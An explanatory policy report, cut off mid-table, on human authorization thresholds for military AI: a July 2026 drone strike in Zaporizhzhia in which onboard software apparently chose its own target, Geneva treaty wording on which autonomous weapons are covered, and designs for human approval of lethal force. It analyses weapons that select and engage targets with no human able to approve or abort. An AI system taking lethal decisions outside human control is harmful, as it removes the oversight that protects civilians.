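# Human authorization thresholds for military AI and a treaty on autonomous weapons

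## What a human authorization threshold is and what law already requires

A human authorization threshold is the point at which a military decision may not go ahead without the approval of a responsible human. Armed forces have long had such points. For example, a pilot waits for clearance to fire, and in the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. Software that can find, recognize and attack targets has made these points less clear, because a person can now activate a weapon and leave the rest of the attack to it. States have discussed the problem in Geneva for more than a decade under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which restricts arms such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Their latest conference ended in November 2026 with an agreement to keep working until 2028, but A News reported that they had not decided whether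 the result will be legally binding. Until then, the rules are the general law of armed conflict and each state's orders to its own forces.

### One strike, from launch to impact

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone exploded near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three people, including a 19-year-old student. The New York Times reconstructed the attack with help from Ukrainian officers, drone experts and specialists who had examined the wreckage. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, which relayed the findings, operators directed the drone to the gas station. On the final stretch of the flight, onboard software selected the object to hit, apparently propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a building beside the station and exploded before reaching the tanks.

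Such a drone uses computer vision. Developers train the software on thousands of images of a broad category, such as "military truck" or "person", and in flight it searches the camera picture for a match, as International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians* describes.

A person could have made a decision at four points in this attack. Somebody chose the mission, in this case an attack on a gas station. Somebody activated the weapon by launching it with software already trained to look for certain objects. Those two decisions can be seconds apart, but in a larger operation a commander may make the first and a drone crew the second, with different information. Nobody approved the target, because the operators chose only the address and left the software to pick the object. It seems nobody could abort the attack either, because the Ukrainian side reported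 that these drones carried no antennas for remote control.

All this evidence comes from one side of the war. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* points out that Russia has not publicly confirmed any autonomous targeting. The missing antennas prove little by themselves, since a drone flying to fixed coordinates does not need them either. The data that researchers read off a computing module is better evidence, because it included terrain images and code listing the categories of object the system was to recognize and attack.

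### In, on and out of the loop

Soldiers and diplomats usually describe these arrangements by where the human is relative to "the loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding whether to fire, and firing. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot engage until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the weapon engages by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the target or can intervene once the weapon is active.

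Some weapons fit these labels well. The American Patriot air-defense system can select incoming missiles by itself, but an operator must press a "Confirm" button before it fires, according to The Strategist's *Regulating autonomous weapons*. The Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that has protected US Navy ships since 1980, normally runs under direct human control. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to automatic mode and supervises.

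An ordinary air-to-air missile is harder to classify. A pilot identifies a hostile aircraft on radar and fires; the missile then flies to a set volume of air, turns on its own radar, finds the aircraft and steers into it. *Principles into Practice* uses this example to show that the classification depends on where one draws the loop. A human is in the loop if it is drawn around the pilot's decision to launch, but not if it is drawn around the missile's guidance. A single system can also change category. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, quotes the scholar Brian Cox on a weapon that can run in any of the three modes, depending on the operator's preference.

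Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US policy on autonomous weapons in 2023, would drop terms like "human in the loop" for such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) argues that such terms imply a kind of constant supervision that existing guided missiles do not have. He writes that his office deliberately left "human in the loop" out of the policy. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a requirement that a commander can meet before launch.

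The confusion has practical effects. In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, says the document describes a move from humans initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which puts a human on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". Both statements can be true if the official used "loop" to mean a wider decision process, but an outsider cannot tell. A usable threshold therefore has to name the decision, the person who makes it and the latest moment they can make it.

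### Remotely operated weapons, decision support and autonomous weapons

With a remotely operated weapon, a person at the other end of a data link chooses the target and fires, though software may help the weapon navigate or hold a course. Armies want drones that can continue alone largely because jamming can cut the link. But a drone that navigates without satellite signals is not autonomous in the relevant sense if a person still picks the target. For example, Ukraine's defense ministry says that with its newer interceptor drones, an operator selects the incoming aircraft and orders the engagement, and the interceptor then chases it.

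Decision-support systems propose targets or courses of action for a human to decide on, and do not fire weapons themselves. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) traces them back to the 1970s, when programmers wrote their decision trees by hand; current systems learn from data. One of the paper's examples is MetaConstellation, made by the American company Palantir. It combines satellite images, radar, ship-tracking signals and social media posts, detects and tracks objects in them, and can alert users when conditions they have set are met. Formally, a person approves every action that follows. The worry is that people under pressure tend to accept a machine's suggestions, a habit known as automation bias, and so may approve them with less judgement of their own.

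An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without a human carrying out those steps. This definition is close to the wording that government experts agreed in Geneva in September 2026, and it includes systems that do not use AI.

The difference between these categories can be small, and the same camera and code could fit either one. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US Department of Defense policy, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" only if it engages individual targets or a "specific target group" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. A lawyer defending the Zaporizhzhia strike might say that the operators had selected a specific group, the propane tanks at one gas station, and left the software only the choice among them. A critic would reply that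 the software was looking for propane tanks in general and would have attacked any that came into view.

### What the law of armed conflict already requires

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to autonomous weapons as it does to other weapons. Three of its duties matter most for targeting. Under distinction, attackers must tell military objectives from civilians and civilian property, and attack only military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Under precautions in attack, those in charge must do what is feasible to spare civilians, including checking the target and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

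The gas station shows why a machine's recognition of an object does not fulfill these duties. A fuel depot can be a lawful target if it supplies an army, though it is not publicly known whether this one did. Even if it did, someone still had to estimate how many drivers and staff would be there at that hour and weigh the expected harm to them against the military value of the fuel. Software trained to find propane tanks does not make that estimate, so unless someone weighed the harm before launch, nobody did. The duty to call off an attack is even harder to meet when nobody can communicate with the weapon after launch. The law requires only feasible precautions, and a commander facing heavy jamming could argue that a control link was not feasible. The natural answer is that the commander must then set tighter limits in advance on where, when and against what the weapon may act.

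These duties fall on states and on the people who plan, order and carry out attacks, since a weapon cannot join a treaty or stand trial. In 2019, states party to the CCW endorsed guiding principles that include "human responsibility for decisions on the use of lethal force must be retained". But Amoroso and Tamburrini observe in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* that international consensus goes no further, because states do not agree on what human control requires.

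None of the three duties requires a human to approve each individual target. Horowitz takes this as a reason for confidence in the existing rules, because a person is responsible for the act both when a commander authorizes force and when a pilot launches a missile that cannot be recalled. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organization most closely associated with IHL, draws the opposite conclusion. It points out that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which object it will strike, or when, and it wants binding rules that prohibit unpredictable systems and systems designed to target people. They disagree over how much a person can decide in advance and still have made the judgements the law requires. The answer depends heavily on the setting, since an empty stretch of sea changes less between launch and impact than a city street does.

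Another duty, legal review, arises long before any attack. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances" (as quoted by the ICRC). *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) notes that this is one of the few rules of IHL that apply in peacetime. Most states are party to the protocol. The ICRC's *Legal Review of New Weapons* adds that some states outside it also conduct reviews, and the United States is one of them.

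Article 36, however, does not specify how to carry out a review, as the ICRC acknowledges in its guide to the subject, and it does not mention software updates. According to The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict*, the ICRC holds that modifying a cleared weapon in a way that affects its use triggers a new review. Retraining a drone to attack another category of object would seem to qualify. Even a thorough review covers only the weapon and its expected uses, and leaves the decision on each strike to the people who order it.

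### What "binding" means, and who can change a rule

A state can write a threshold into several kinds of document, which differ in whom they bind and how easy they are to undo.

| Instrument | Whom it obliges | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The states that have joined it | Its parties together, under the treaty's own procedure; a single state can usually leave after giving notice |
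| National statute | Everyone subject to that state's law, including ministers and the armed forces | The legislature |
| Military directive | The issuing ministry and its forces | The official who issued it, or anyone above that official |
| Political declaration | Nobody in law; breaking it costs reputation | Each government, for itself, at any time |

A statute and a directive may look the same to a soldier, since disobeying either can end a career, but the executive branch can change a directive on its own. A deputy secretary of defense approved the current US directive, number 3000.09, in January 2023, and the holder of that office can waive its extra review of certain autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. In June 2026 President Trump, without a vote in Congress, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive. The order requires a new version within 90 days and a review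 every year, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the deadline fell in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text.

Senator Mark Kelly has tried to keep humans in authority over lethal force through a provision in the annual defense bill (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The provision binds nobody until the bill becomes law, but after that a defense secretary could not remove it alone.

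Some Pentagon documents are even weaker than the directive, including a 2021 memo that set out six tenets for responsible AI. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, surveyed officials on ten AI projects. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. "It's a memo, right, at the end of the day," the review's director, Alissa Czyz, said in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Still, the results are what one would expect from a memo that officials consider important but are not required to follow.

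### Strategic decisions

Some military decisions can determine whether states go to war or survive one. These include using nuclear weapons, starting a war, and attacking the systems an enemy uses to detect incoming missiles or command its forces, even with a small weapon. A cheap drone might disable a warning radar in what would formally be a routine strike on military equipment. But a nuclear-armed state that suddenly loses its radars cannot tell whether a larger attack is coming, and may decide to fire while it still can.

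The responsible human in these cases is a head of state or government, and software is likely to matter first as decision support, by shaping what that person believes. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review promised a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decisions to start or end nuclear use, so the pledge covers the analysis as well as the launch. Horowitz dislikes the phrase "human in the loop" in other contexts but thinks it arguably makes sense here. The pledge is a statement of policy, and a later administration can withdraw it.

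The Lieber Institute's *Reentering the Loop* gives an example of why people want a human in the loop. Accounts that emerged after the Cold War indicate that a Russian officer's refusal narrowly averted a nuclear launch in response to a supposed attack. His presence alone would not have been enough; he also had the opportunity to refuse and doubted what he was being told.

### An invented unit for the worked examples

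A hypothetical unit with invented figures makes the choice of threshold more concrete. The unit fires about 600 loitering munitions a quarter, or six to seven a day. A loitering munition is a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds a target, then dives into it.

If a person must approve every engagement, meaning each use of force by a weapon against one target, the unit needs up to 600 approvals a quarter. If a commander may instead approve a whole mission by limiting the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of engagements, the unit needs 50 approvals when it sends its munitions out twelve at a time. If the only approval required is the one that cleared the weapon for service, the unit needs none. Under all three rules, its commander could report that a human had authorized the use of force.

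## Defining which weapons are covered and how autonomous they are

A directive or treaty on autonomous weapons applies to the invented unit only if the unit's munitions count as autonomous weapons. A few words in the definition can include or exclude whole classes of weapon. Diplomats in Geneva argued for much of 2025 and 2026 over paragraph 25 of their final report, which addresses this question. The paragraph identifies the systems to which the rest of the text applies and, as Pakistan's delegate reminded the others, does not itself prohibit or permit anything.

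### What a weapon is for, what it can do and how people use it

A design test covers a weapon if its makers built it to find and attack targets on its own. This gives manufacturers certainty because they know what they intended, but outsiders have to take their word for it. A drone sold as "operator-confirmed" would fall outside the test even if it had an automatic mode, as would a weapon whose users later load software that its makers never planned for. Protocol III of the CCW has a similar problem. It covers incendiary weapons "primarily designed" to start fires or burn people, and white phosphorus shells largely fall outside it because armies class them as smoke or illumination rounds.

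In the debate on August 31, 2026, China proposed describing autonomous weapons as "designed to be used to kill people". India also preferred "designed to", though not as a condition of agreement, and argued that leaving out "primarily" would avoid the old disputes. Switzerland objected that the phrase would shift attention from what a system can do to its stated purpose. The chair of the expert group, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, was also wary, though he noted that the wording appears in another protocol. These exchanges come from a machine-generated transcript, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

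A capability test covers any weapon that can do these things, regardless of who made it or how its owners normally use it. *Towards Multilateral Policy on AWS* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also starts from capability. The test requires no evidence of intent, and an inspector with access to the weapon could at least try it out. But it misses a weapon that lacks the necessary software now and could receive it later. It also covers many weapons, including defensive guns that navies have used for decades. Chile and France answered that a weapon can fall within the definition without being banned.

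A use test depends on whether the machine chose the target in a particular attack. This suits the law of armed conflict, which mostly regulates conduct. But the test doesn't cover anything that happens before an attack, such as development, stockpiling and sale, and the evidence needed to apply it is usually in the attacker's own records.

A treaty can cover both how a weapon is designed and how it is used. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed banning systems "designed or used" so that the presence of a person triggers them. Under that wording, a manufacturer could not excuse itself by saying that customers misused the product, and an army could not justify using it against people by saying that it was meant for tanks.

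### How the Geneva definition changed

The UN's disarmament office lists the adopted report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3 (UNODA, 2026). The wording of paragraph 25 given here comes from drafts and debate transcripts, so the adopted paragraph may differ in places.

In September 2025 the draft covered weapons that can "select and engage a target" without human intervention. A few delegations wanted to restore "identify", which had appeared in earlier versions, but they turned out to mean different things by it, according to Varella (2025) in *Make It or Break It*, a report for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will. Some meant recognizing an object that matches a stored description, as the Zaporizhzhia drone apparently did with propane tanks. Others meant creating the description itself. Many autonomous weapons cannot do that, so under that second meaning, adding "identify" would have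 excluded them from the definition. The ICRC supplied language to settle the meaning.

The December 18 draft of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) characterized a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components that can "identify", select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system met this definition even if an operator had set the "parameters of the target(s)", and even if it could be used only to damage objects or injure people. Another clause left room for later changes. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, noted that by March 2026 consensus was forming around including "identify" and the debate had moved to how to word it.

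Read literally, the clause on parameters could have covered ordinary guided missiles, because an operator who enters "the tank at this crossroads" sets parameters just as one who enters "tanks" does. During 2026 the chair therefore worked with two sentences, which became subparagraph 25(a). The first covers a system even if a human merely designs, programs or otherwise determines "a set of potential targets or characteristics thereof". The second excludes a system if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or group of targets. Brazil understood this exception as a way to keep out fire-and-forget weapons, meaning missiles that need no guidance from the crew after launch.

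On August 31, most of the argument was about the word "group". Pakistan pointed out that soldiers normally define groups by their characteristics. If "vehicles with this outline" can be a group, the exception cancels the inclusion sentence, and the definition doesn't cover a munition sent to hunt a category of object over a wide area. Pakistan called that munition the paradigm case. The ICRC had the same concern about "tanks in general".

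The chair had already changed the wording to "specific group of targets". The ICRC, Brazil and Switzerland preferred "group of specific targets", so that people would have to know each object in the group. The chair had deliberately avoided that word order, and Russia rejected it.

Brazil raised another point that the final reading does not seem to address. A person may direct a loitering munition at one particular vehicle, but it may then circle for hours or even days before striking, and by then the surroundings may be nothing like those at launch. Brazil wanted the exception to apply only where people had determined "the time and circumstances of the engagement" as well as the target.

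South Africa asked that weapons be able to "positively identify" a target. It meant this as a safeguard, but if the definition of covered weapons included this requirement, a weapon that identifies its targets badly could fall outside the rules.

States also renewed their disagreement over the word "lethal". Russia wanted the paragraph to cover only engagements "causing death to a person", arguing that attacks on infrastructure alone were outside the group's mandate. The United States and India proposed the wording "with lethal force". Switzerland preferred the existing text, which does not exclude a weapon just because it can destroy objects without killing anyone.

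### The reading that the chair put on record

On September 3 the chair circulated a revised draft and asked delegates to leave paragraph 25 alone for the moment because "we are still doing some thinking on that", according to the United Nations transcript. The next day, hours before the group adopted its report, he read out how paragraph 25 was to be understood.

According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, "including the manner of engagement". The draft under discussion on August 31 still used "can". The designers' purpose and the system's primary function do not matter, and the chair noted that the group had considered proposals based on those criteria and not adopted them. The remark about the manner of engagement probably refers to wording on lethal force. If so, the definition covers a drone able to kill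 people even when its users send it only against radars.

He then explained that, in the exception, a "specific group of targets" is one that the personnel have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If people name only a category or class, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the definition still covers the system. This mostly answers Pakistan's objection. It also helps with the case of the gas station in Zaporizhzhia, because a lawyer for the attackers would now have to show that the operators had identified those tanks, not just chosen the address.

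When the chair invited comments, only Turkey spoke, mainly to make a general statement that called paragraph 25 "descriptive". Because no one else commented, the chair's reading has some authority. But the chair gave it only orally, so a government that dislikes it can rely on the text alone, where "specific group of targets" might still mean every tank in a valley. Drafters of a binding treaty would do well to include the chair's explanation in the text.

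The paragraph also contains a tension between its opening, which defines systems by what they are capable of, and its exception, which depends on what people determined before a given attack. The same drone could therefore fall outside the definition when its crew picks out a particular howitzer, and inside it later that day when the crew tells it to look for howitzers. The most workable interpretation is that capability determines which weapons a state must declare, test and keep records on, while the exception determines which attacks the extra rules govern. The chair did not put it that way, and a strict reader could conclude that a system falls outside the definition altogether if its owner promises to use it only against targets that people have chosen.

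That matters more because, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), references to design and development were removed from the adopted report after Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes. The definition describes the machine, but fewer of the provisions that rely on that definition now apply before anyone uses the machine.

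### The American definition

The US directive of 2023 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This is also a capability test. The directive's treatment of weapons aimed at a "specific target group" closely resembles the Geneva exception, and both give a formation as an example. The American text omits "identify", but this makes little difference because a weapon can hardly select a target it has not recognized. It does not require the weapon to be lethal either.

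The directive excludes mines by name. In Geneva, it is less clear whether they are covered. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told AFP that an anti-personnel mine is autonomous "in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it" (Gulf News, *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?*). Lawyers could disagree about whether a pressure plate "identifies" anything.

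The Pentagon's definition may change soon, because President Trump ordered an update to its directive in June 2026. According to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder*, written by a former member of the US delegation in Geneva, the order says the update must ensure "deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". That aim concerns authority and gives the drafters no guidance on what counts as an autonomous weapon. Senator Kelly's provision in the defense bill would require the military to design and use autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility". Unless the statute defines the term, the Pentagon could narrow that duty by editing its directive, for instance by letting a type of vehicle count as a specific target group.

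### Autonomy that a software setting switches on

Capability is hard to define when it depends on software. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a US military specification for technical manuals, calls for a description of a ship's manual, semiautomatic and automatic capabilities for matching weapons to threats. The gun and the radar are the same in each mode. Under a definition based on capability, the ship has an autonomous weapon as soon as the automatic mode is installed, whereas under one based on use, it has one only while someone has selected that mode.

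A small drone's code for autonomous operation may be installed and ready to use, installed but locked, or not installed but available as an update. A sensible rule counts locked code as a capability, because whoever holds the key can unlock it in moments without anyone outside noticing. Counting code that isn't installed is harder to justify. Almost any armed drone with a camera and a decent processor could run target-recognition software, so the definition would cover most remotely operated drones and no longer distinguish them from autonomous weapons.

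The rule therefore has to apply when new software is installed. The December 2025 draft asked states to review modifications that significantly affect a system's identification, selection and engagement functions. An update that adds a class of target or removes a confirmation step would meet that description, even if the engineers regard it as routine. A changed default might meet it too. For example, one line in a configuration file may determine whether a drone that loses its data link turns back, destroys itself, or carries on and chooses a target alone.

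### From ten levels to a profile

A definition only separates the weapons it covers from those it doesn't. People who must set limits also want to know how autonomous a weapon is, which is usually rated on a scale.

The best known comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who published it in 1978 in a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. In the version that most writers now use, it has ten levels:

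| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | The person does everything |
| 2–4 | The computer offers all the options, then a few, then one |
| 5 | The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7–9 | The computer acts, then informs the person always, on request, or only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer acts and ignores the person |

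Level 5 corresponds to a human in the loop and level 6 to a human on the loop. The scale is clearer than those phrases, but it describes one decision, and an attack involves several. Suppose someone scores four of them (search, identification, selection and firing) and averages the scores. A target-recommendation system that searches and identifies by itself (level 9) but leaves selection and firing to a person (level 1) averages 5. A weapon also averages 5 if people find and identify a column of vehicles and steer the weapon to it (level 1), but the weapon selects which vehicles to hit and fires by itself (level 9). Few people would want the same rule for both. Using the highest score does not help, because both systems would score 9.

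In 2000, Thomas Sheridan, Raja Parasuraman and Christopher Wickens proposed giving a system separate levels of automation for gathering information, analyzing it, deciding and acting.

In 2024 Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues proposed that states agree on levels of functional autonomy for weapons. Shared levels would help arms control because rivals cannot negotiate a limit at "level 3" until they agree on what it means. Car engineers already share a scale from 0 to 5, based on who drives, who watches the road and who takes over when something goes wrong. Unlike driving, which is one continuous task, an attack can pass from a satellite to an analyst to a drone. Common levels would therefore be more useful if states agreed on them for each function and did not add them into a single total.

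Five functions are enough for most purposes: searching an area for candidates, identifying an object by matching it to a description, selecting it for attack, engaging it by applying force, and aborting an attack already under way. For each function, the profile records whether a person acts, the machine acts after approval, the machine acts subject to a veto, or the machine acts alone. For abort, it also records the last moment at which stopping is possible, because level 6 covers veto windows of both two seconds and ten minutes.

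### Four test cases

The table gives a typical configuration of each system and the result under paragraph 25 as the chair explained it.

| System | Search and identify | Select | Engage | Abort | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's close-in gun, automatic mode | Machine | Machine, subject to veto | Machine, subject to veto | Person, within seconds | Yes |
| Drone locked onto one tank by its operator | Person | Person | Machine | Person, while the link lasts | No |
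| AI-generated target list | Machine | Person, from the list | Person, with a separate weapon | Person, if the weapon allows it | No |
| Swarm sent against a class of target | Machine | Machine | Machine | Person, while the link lasts | Yes |

The gun is the easiest case, but whether it is covered still depends on the test. The inclusion sentence covers it because the crew sets the criteria for a threat and the gun finds the objects that meet them. China's wording would probably leave it out because it is designed to destroy missiles. A test based purely on how the gun is used would cover it only in automatic mode.

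Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch of its flight, often after jamming has cut the link to its operator. If the operator has locked the drone onto one tank, a person has determined the specific target and the exception applies. If the drone loses that tank behind a building and the software locks onto another, the machine has selected a new target. Public descriptions seldom make clear which of these a drone can do. The American LUCAS drone, used against Iran in February 2026, "navigates autonomously towards a target and detonates on impact", according to RSIS's *International Regulation of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). That description would fit both a drone that flies to coordinates chosen by a person and one that recognizes objects.

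The talks exclude target lists because a list is not a weapon and a person decides what to do with it. Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy called the scope of the talks "very narrow" for this reason, and pointed to the American campaign in Iran, with as many as 1,000 targets a day. The exclusion is defensible if the person really decides. But an officer who approves a long list in a few minutes has formally "determined the specific target" every time. If the list goes straight to drones that attack whatever is on it, the list and the drones together begin to look like one weapon system.

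Whether a weapon is covered can depend on how the definition treats parts in different places, an issue that swarms make unavoidable. One drone may spot a launcher, a second may compute which drone should attack, and a third may dive at the target. No single drone identifies, selects and engages the target. Russia wanted the definition to cover systems whose attacking and supporting elements are separate units. The United States objected to the phrase "functionally integrated" but offered wording about components "whose integrated functions enable the system" to do all three. The two governments wanted much the same thing on this point, since both versions would treat the swarm as one system.

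A harder case is a swarm sent against ten launchers that analysts have individually identified. The exception applies because people have determined a specific group of targets, even though the machines assign drones to launchers. If an eleventh vehicle joins the formation during the flight, nobody has determined that target on the chair's reading, and the system falls under the definition again if its software adds the vehicle. A commander relying on the exception should therefore give the swarm a closed list of targets, not only an area on a map.

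### The example unit's profile

In this invented example, the unit's munition has two modes, and the crew picks one from a menu before launch. The crew used confirm mode for 30 of the quarter's 50 missions and area mode for the other 20.

| Function | Confirm mode (360 munitions) | Area mode (240 munitions) |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Machine, inside an area the commander draws | Machine, inside an area the commander draws |
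| Identify | Machine, against stored vehicle types | Machine, against stored vehicle types |
| Select | Machine proposes, operator approves | Machine alone |
| Engage | Machine, after approval | Machine alone |
| Abort | Operator, until three seconds before impact, while the link lasts | Operator, until three seconds before impact, while the link lasts |
| If the link fails | Ditches, unless the operator has already approved the target | Keeps searching and attacks |

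If the maker describes the munition as operator-confirmed, a design test could cover none of the 600. A capability test covers all of them, because every munition has the area mode. A use test covers 240. Paragraph 25 starts with all 600 but covers only 240 if approving the machine's proposal counts as determining the specific target. The chair's explanation does not settle whether it does.

Suppose an update changes one default, so that a munition in confirm mode continues without the operator when it loses its link. If a quarter of the 360 munitions in that mode lose the link before the operator has approved anything, 90 more munitions select their own targets. The total rises from 240 to 330, although the crews chose the same menu option as before and the hardware is unchanged.

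## Setting the threshold for lethal force

Most proposals for a threshold on lethal force follow one of four designs. In the first three, a human approves every target, approves a whole mission within limits, or supervises the weapon and can abort its attacks. The fourth bans some uses regardless of who approves them.

| Design | Who approves | What they must know | When approval lapses | What requires a new approval |
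|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every target | An operator or commander who can observe the target | What the object is and who is near it | The weapon loses the target, or a set time passes | Any other target |
| Approve a mission | A commander, before activation | How the weapon behaves and what it may meet in the area | The time or the number of engagements runs out | Another type of target, more area, more time or more engagements |
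| Supervise and abort | A commander activates the weapon; a supervisor lets each attack go ahead | What the weapon is about to attack, early enough to stop it | The supervisor loses contact or leaves | Restarting after an abort or a gap in supervision |
| Ban the use | Nobody | Whether the ban covers the planned use | Does not apply | No approval is possible |

The first and third designs can look alike on a screen, but a weapon that needs an operator's approval for each target will not attack if the operator looks away, while a supervised weapon will attack if its supervisor does.

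Human supervision also stops working shortly before impact. According to the United Nations transcript, Finland's delegate said in Geneva in September 2026 that every weapon has a point of no return after which nobody can abort the attack, but that an autonomous weapon's own software could still abort it. That might save lives, but it would not be human supervision, because the software would be making the decision.

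A force can choose different designs for different weapons. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose "if-then" rules, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine how much human control each use requires. Their scale has five levels, and at the highest a human selects the targets and initiates every attack. Under such rules, a ship's gun on the open sea and a munition over a town could have different thresholds.

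### Jamming, speed and swarms

Requiring a human to approve each target is the strictest rule short of a ban. The practical objections are that jamming can cut off the operator, some threats arrive too fast for a person to approve a response, and a swarm may find more targets at once than an operator can review.

Jamming has not stopped people from selecting targets in Ukraine. WGCU's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reported in November that people still remotely controlled the AI-assisted weapons used there and in Gaza. That claim is too broad if the findings about the July strike in Zaporizhzhia are right, because that drone apparently chose its own target. But operators of Ukraine's newer interceptor drones order the engagement before the chase begins, so a person can still approve the attack despite jamming. Both armies also fly drones that trail a fiber-optic cable,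 which is immune to radio jamming but limits their range and movement.

Jamming does prevent people from approving a target that nobody could see before the link failed. In the example unit, whose figures are all invented, suppose that every munition needed approval for its target and that 25% lost the link before receiving it. Then 150 of the 600 munitions would have to ditch each quarter. A ministry might find that too expensive, but the unit could still follow the rule, and the expense has to be weighed against the rule's benefits.

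Missile defense is a better argument against per-target approval. Singapore's delegate said that threats can arrive within seconds, too fast for a person to intervene meaningfully. For example, a missile detected by radar 15 kilometers away and flying at 300 meters per second arrives in 50 seconds. If ten arrive together, an operator has five seconds for each, including the time the gun needs to fire.

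However, this argument applies only to a narrow class of weapons. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organization PAX, says older defensive systems are easier to control because they sit beside their users, who notice when the surroundings change, and because they look for simple targets such as projectiles in the sky. A munition searching for vehicles along a distant road has neither advantage, and its crew is rarely seconds away from being hit. A rule can therefore allow mission approval for close-in defense without allowing it for all weapons.

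A swarm may find targets faster than one operator can assess them. The example unit launches its munitions twelve at a time. If all twelve find a target within two minutes, one operator has ten seconds for each, which may be too little for a real decision. Adding operators or staggering launches would help at this scale, but not with a swarm of hundreds.

A person's approval is also harder to define when it covers a swarm. The Geneva definition, as adopted, covers weapons and components "operating together". The legal scholar Aurel Sari argues in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this combination is not fixed, because one sensor may spot a target and another component confirm it, and these roles can change with the circumstances. A commander could deal with this by listing the munitions and outside sensors that may take part, but would lose some flexibility.

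### The control provisions in paragraphs 31 to 36

If a commander approves a mission instead of each target, human control over the use of force depends mostly on the limits set for the mission. The set of elements that the expert group adopted in September 2026 lists the kinds of limit but gives no figures for them. As with paragraph 25, the wording given here may differ in places from the adopted text. UNODA lists drafts dated December 18, June 5, July 7 and September 3. Delegates renumbered the paragraphs during the final week, and for a time the measures in paragraph 36 were in paragraph 38.

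Paragraphs 31 to 34 contain prohibitions, many of which repeat existing law, including the bans on inherently indiscriminate weapons and on attacks against civilians. Under these paragraphs, states should also refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL, but the December draft let them keep a minimum number for training and for developing countermeasures. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants called this a loophole.

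Paragraph 32, which matters most for a threshold, prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as IHL requires, so no commander can approve such a use. Whether people can do this depends on the setting as well as the weapon. A commander may be able to anticipate what a munition will do over an empty plain but not over a market.

Commanders therefore need to know how the weapon behaves. According to Acheson, some participants complained that the December draft omitted earlier language on predictability, traceability and reliability. The July draft restored these requirements and included explainability, and the ICRC treated them as necessary alongside paragraph 32. One delegation suggested asking only that a system be ["sufficiently or adequately predictable and explainable"](United Nations) to inform human judgement.

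According to Human Rights Watch, the adopted report dropped all four terms. The chair's later summary, in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, describes a requirement that remains: people must be able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects. Commanders must still anticipate those effects, but the text no longer specifies the qualities a weapon needs for them to do so.

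Paragraph 35 allows the use of autonomous weapons only in accordance with the law, and delegations disagreed about which law. Human Rights Watch says the final text refers only to IHL. The chair's summary uses the broader phrase "international law applicable in armed conflict", which could include some human rights law.

Paragraph 36 contains the general standard and the measures that put it into practice. The table compares the December draft with the text under debate in the final week.

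| Subject | December 2025 | September 2026 |
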